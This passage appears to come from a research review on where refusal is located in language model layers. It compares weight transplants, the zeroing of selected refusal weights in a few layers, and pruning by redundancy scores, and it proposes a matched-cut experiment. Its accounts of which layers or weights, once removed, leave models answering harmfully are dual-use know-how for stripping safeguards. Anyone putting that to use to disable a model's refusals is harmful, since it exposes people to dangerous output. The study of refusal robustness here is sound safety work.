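Transplanting MLP weights restored at least 2.7 times as many refusals as transplanting attention weights in every comparison. In a further test of the Qwen pair on 100 prompts, the MLP transplant gave 61 refusals and the attention transplant gave 8. This fits Wei and colleagues' finding that safety and general ability overlap less in the MLP. But the MLP has about seven times as many weights as attention in the Qwen pair and about four times as many in the Llama pair, so each MLP weight doesn't necessarily contribute more to refusal than each attention weight.

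The MLP transplant also transferred over-refusal. On the larger test, the Qwen hybrid refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts. The researchers appear to have chosen harmless prompts that the safety-trained model wrongly refused, so this isn't an ordinary over-refusal rate.

Zong and colleagues then divided the MLP weights into blocks of four layers. Starting from the untrained partner, they added whichever block produced the most refusals, then the next best, and so on. They ran six searches, one for each combination of model pair and test, and layers 8–11 came first in all of them.

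Its lead was small. In four searches it beat the next-best block by one prompt, such as 7 refusals to 6. In the other two it tied with other blocks and won because its answers were more often safe in some other way. In the Llama pair it never restored more than 2 refusals out of 30. On the 100-prompt test it restored 13, against 11 for layers 20–23. The models' outputs were also partly random, so a second run could have given different counts.

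The same block came first in every search, which is stronger evidence than any single margin because chance alone would rarely produce that result. But the searches within a pair share the same weights, so they aren't six independent confirmations.

Adding a block sometimes reduced refusal. In the Qwen pair, refusals on TwinPrompt rose to 24 with six blocks and fell to 19 with all seven. Five of the six searches had at least one such drop, although some drops were small enough to be noise. A layer's effect depends on which others are present, so it is hard to assign each layer a fixed share of refusal.

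The two pairs also differed in which half of the model mattered more. On the 100-prompt test of the Qwen pair, transplanting the first half of the layers restored 24 refusals and the second half 44. In the Llama pair, the first half restored 18 refusals on TwinPrompt and 10 on AdvBench, while the second half restored none on either. (The Llama comparison may include the effects of general instruction training. The safety-trained model comes from the instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B, but its partner is listed as the plain version.)

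Transplants test whether a block is enough to restore refusal, but pruning it is safe only if refusal doesn't require it. If either of two blocks could produce refusals alone, transplanting either would restore refusal, but removing just one would leave refusal intact. Every transplant search could therefore select a block that is safe to prune. If refusal required both blocks, transplanting just one would not restore it, but removing one would end it.

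### Removing refusal weights from a few layers

To test which layers refusal needs, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, used the method of Wei and colleagues to select a set of weights, spread throughout a model, whose removal stops the model from refusing. They then zeroed only the selected weights within a limited range of layers, and kept narrowing the range as long as the model's answers stayed about as harmful as when all the selected weights were removed.

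In each of three models, removing the weights from five to seven consecutive layers was enough to make answers about as harmful as removing them from every layer. On a scale from 0 to 1, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers scored 0.72 for harmfulness when the weights were removed only from layers 11–15 and 0.69 when they were removed from all 32 layers, a difference within the margin of error.

These ranges may not be the only ones that would work, because the search followed one successful range at a time. Orgad and colleagues removed only selected weights from each layer, and deleting the same layers entirely would do much more damage to the model's other abilities.

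They ran the same search for weights that help a model write harmful answers once it has stopped refusing. No range of layers spanning a quarter of the model or less was enough to disable that ability. Cutting a few layers might therefore remove refusal but leave the model able to give harmful help, if those layers were the ones refusal needs and removing them did little other damage.

The three studies place refusal at quite different depths. In the table, relative depth runs from the start of the first listed layer to the end of the last:

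| Study | Model | Layers, numbered from 0 | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 2–6 of 32 | 6–22% |
| | Llama-2-7B | 4–6 of 32 | 13–22% |
| Zong and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B pair | 8–11 of 32 | 25–38% |
| | Qwen pair | 8–11 of 28 | 29–43% |
| Orgad and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 11–15 of 32 | 34–50% |
| | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 24–29 of 48 | 50–63% |
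| | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 40–46 of 64 | 63–73% |

(Zhao and colleagues may count the embedding step as layer 0, in which case their ranges would start and end one layer earlier than the table shows.)

### Where redundancy scores cut

Dhoka and colleagues list the exact layers that they removed for having low Block Influence:

| Model | Layers removed, numbered from 0 | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
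| Llama-3.2-1B | 12 and 13 of 16 | 75–88% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13–16 and 24–26 of 28 | 46–61% and 86–96% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 6 and 20–22 of 24 | 25–29% and 83–96% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 8 and 13 of 16 | 50–56% and 81–88% |

Layers 8–11 in the transplant study cover roughly 25–43% of depth. Only one of the 15 removed layers, SmolLM2's layer 6, falls in that range, compared with about three expected if the layers were chosen at random. Fifteen layers are too few to show that pruning by Block Influence removes layers in this range less often than chance, but there is no sign that it removes them more often. Comparing layer numbers instead of relative depth also gives one match, OLMo's layer 8.

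The ranges that Orgad and colleagues found overlap more with these cuts. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost layers at 46–61% of its depth, close to the 50–63% that mattered in the larger Qwen2.5-14B. Llama-3.2-1B is the clearest mismatch because its two removed layers lie deeper than every range in the first table, yet its refusal gap shrank by more than half.

Other redundancy scores choose different layers. Yun and colleagues list which seven layers three methods would remove from Llama-3.1-8B:

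| Method | Layers removed | Perplexity | Average task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8.5 | 67.8% |
| Shortened LLaMA (effect on perplexity) | 8–12, 25, 26 | 18.6 | 49.4% |
| SLEB (repeated removal and rescoring) | 10–12, 19, 24–26 | 679 | 44.9% |
| LoRP (similarity between layers) | 10, 22–27 | 42.0 | 57.2% |

Shortened LLaMA removes all of layers 8–11, whether the layers are numbered from 0 or 1. Yun and colleagues' method, LoRP, removes only one of them. If those layers are as important for refusal as the transplants suggest, Shortened LLaMA's cut should weaken refusal more. Making each cut in a separate copy of the instruct model would test this, though the gap in task accuracy would complicate the comparison.

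The scoring objective also matters. In *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) pruned three 8-billion-parameter models using either perplexity on web text or how strongly the model preferred correct answers to commonsense questions. Pruning by perplexity mostly removed neighboring layers from the middle onwards, while pruning by the question-based score removed layers spread more widely through the model. They changed the text and the objective together, so their results can't separate the two effects. But a model evidently has no single set of redundant layers to compare with the layers needed for refusal.

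### Why refusal falls even when the cut misses

One possible explanation is that earlier layers detect a harmful request and later layers turn that detection into a refusal. Removing late layers could then weaken refusal even if the model still detected the harm. The experiments with looped models and skipped layers gave some support for this, since reducing depth weakened refusal much more than it weakened detection.

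Measurements inside full-depth models are also consistent with it. Elluru and colleagues converted the state at each layer of LLaVA-v1.6-13B directly into word probabilities. For harmful inputs, the probability of words that begin a refusal was 0.05% at layer 12, 1.4% at layer 16 and 19.6% by layer 37. For harmless inputs, it stayed below 2.5% throughout.

Zhao and colleagues compared internal states for harmful and ordinary prompts and found them similar up to about layer 10 and quite different afterwards. The states for jailbreak prompts resembled those for plain harmful prompts through the middle layers and differed only in late layers, which suggests that the jailbreaks mainly interfered with a later step.

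Studies differ on how early models begin to recognize harmful prompts. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) also reports that harmful and harmless prompts diverge from the middle layers onwards. But *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (2024) reports that simple classifiers can tell them apart in early layers. Both findings can be true, because a classifier can use a difference too small to change the average similarity much.

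Recognition and refusal aren't fully separate, however, because weights that support refusal evidently also affect how a model judges requests, at least when asked directly. Orgad and colleagues asked models whether requests were harmful before and after removing refusal weights throughout each model. Before the removal, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct were both right at least 98% of the time, although the researchers had supplied the start of their answers. Afterward, Llama still labeled 99% of harmful requests as harmful, but it gave the same label to 63% of harmless ones. Qwen labeled only 18% of harmful requests as harmful.

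A simpler explanation is that a cut anywhere in the model could harm refusal by disturbing the layers after it. Kim and colleagues point out that removing one layer changes the inputs to all later ones, so the damage from removing several isn't the sum of the damage from removing each alone.

This explanation fits the other results for the four small models. The same cuts nearly eliminated math and function calling, so it would be surprising if refusal were completely unaffected. The explanation can also apply to cuts near the end of a model, even though few layers come after them. The pruned model runs all its layers again for every token it writes, so a late cut can affect each word of a reply and everything that follows.

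The layers refusal depends on may also vary by model. The two transplant pairs differed in which half of the network restored more refusals, and the ranges that Orgad and colleagues found lie deeper in the larger models. They tested only three models from two families, too few to establish a trend with size. The location studies used models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, whereas Dhoka and colleagues pruned models with fewer than 2 billion. A layer 30% of the way through a 16-layer model may not have the same function as one 30% of the way through a 32-layer model.

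General disturbance is the simplest explanation for the results in small models because it doesn't require refusal to be in any particular place, but it could easily operate alongside the other two. The existing experiments can't separate the three explanations, because nobody has located refusal in the same small models and then compared the effects of different cuts.

### An experiment with matched cuts

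The missing experiment would compare refusal after removing layers chosen by a capability score with refusal after removing layers chosen at random, when both removals reduce accuracy by the same amount. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would be a good model to start with because researchers have already looked for refusal in it and listed redundant layers for its base version.

Comparing scored cuts with random cuts of the same size wouldn't be fair, because random layers usually matter more for general ability than layers scored as redundant. A random cut of two layers might reduce accuracy as much as a scored cut of five. Researchers could instead make many random cuts of different sizes and plot how much refusal each one keeps against how much accuracy it keeps. They could then see whether scored cuts keep less refusal than random cuts usually do at the same accuracy.

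Suppose random cuts that leave a model with 80% of its above-chance accuracy preserve, on average, 60% of the refusal gap, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If a Block Influence cut with the same accuracy preserved only 35% of the gap, that would be good evidence of a selective loss of refusal. If it preserved 58%, that would suggest refusal had weakened no more than expected.

Matching on multiple-choice accuracy alone could be badly misleading. Kim and colleagues removed nine layers from Qwen3-8B in two ways that left average accuracy at 53.3% and 54.7%, but average perplexity at about 54,000 and 32. The first model had almost certainly lost the ability to write normal text, so comparing the two models' refusal rates would be pointless. The cuts should therefore also match on perplexity and on tasks that require written answers, such as math and instruction following.

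Researchers would then need to sort the answers to both harmful and harmless prompts into coherent refusals, coherent help and incoherent text. Elluru and colleagues did this for harmful requests. Harmful compliance and over-refusal should be measured on the coherent answers, but the share of incoherent answers matters too. If a model refuses 20 of 100 harmful requests, helps with 20 and writes gibberish for 60, its refusal rate is 50% among coherent answers but 20% overall. If the models produced by two cuts answer different prompts coherently, the fairest comparison uses only the prompts that both answered coherently.

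Existing controls cover parts of this design. *Mask2Shield* compares removing refusal-related MLP channels with removing the same number of random ones, and checks whether the answers are valid text. Orgad and colleagues made a similar comparison for the weights that support harmful answers, and found that zeroing random weights of similar size had almost no effect. But they removed a tiny fraction of the model, whereas deleting even one random layer can do noticeable damage. Neither study tests whether a capability score selects the parts that refusal depends on.

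Two more cuts would help distinguish between the explanations. One would remove layers 8–11 or 11–15, and the other would follow a redundancy score but keep those layers. If refusal depends especially on them, the first cut should weaken refusal more than random cuts that leave the model equally accurate, and the second should preserve more of it than following the score alone. If general disturbance is the main cause, neither choice should make much difference. A classifier trained on each shortened model's internal states could show whether those states still encode the harmfulness of requests the model no longer refuses.

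The test would need more prompts than most of the studies above used. To detect a 10-point difference between two refusal rates near 50% with 80% power, researchers would need about 400 harmful prompts per model. Detecting the same difference between two refusal gaps would take about 800 harmful and 800 harmless prompts per model, or somewhat fewer if both models were given the same prompts.

Computing power shouldn't be the obstacle. Kim and colleagues took about nine minutes on one graphics card to choose seven layers of Llama-3-8B with a simple one-pass method. Most of the work would be generating and checking the answers after dozens of random cuts.
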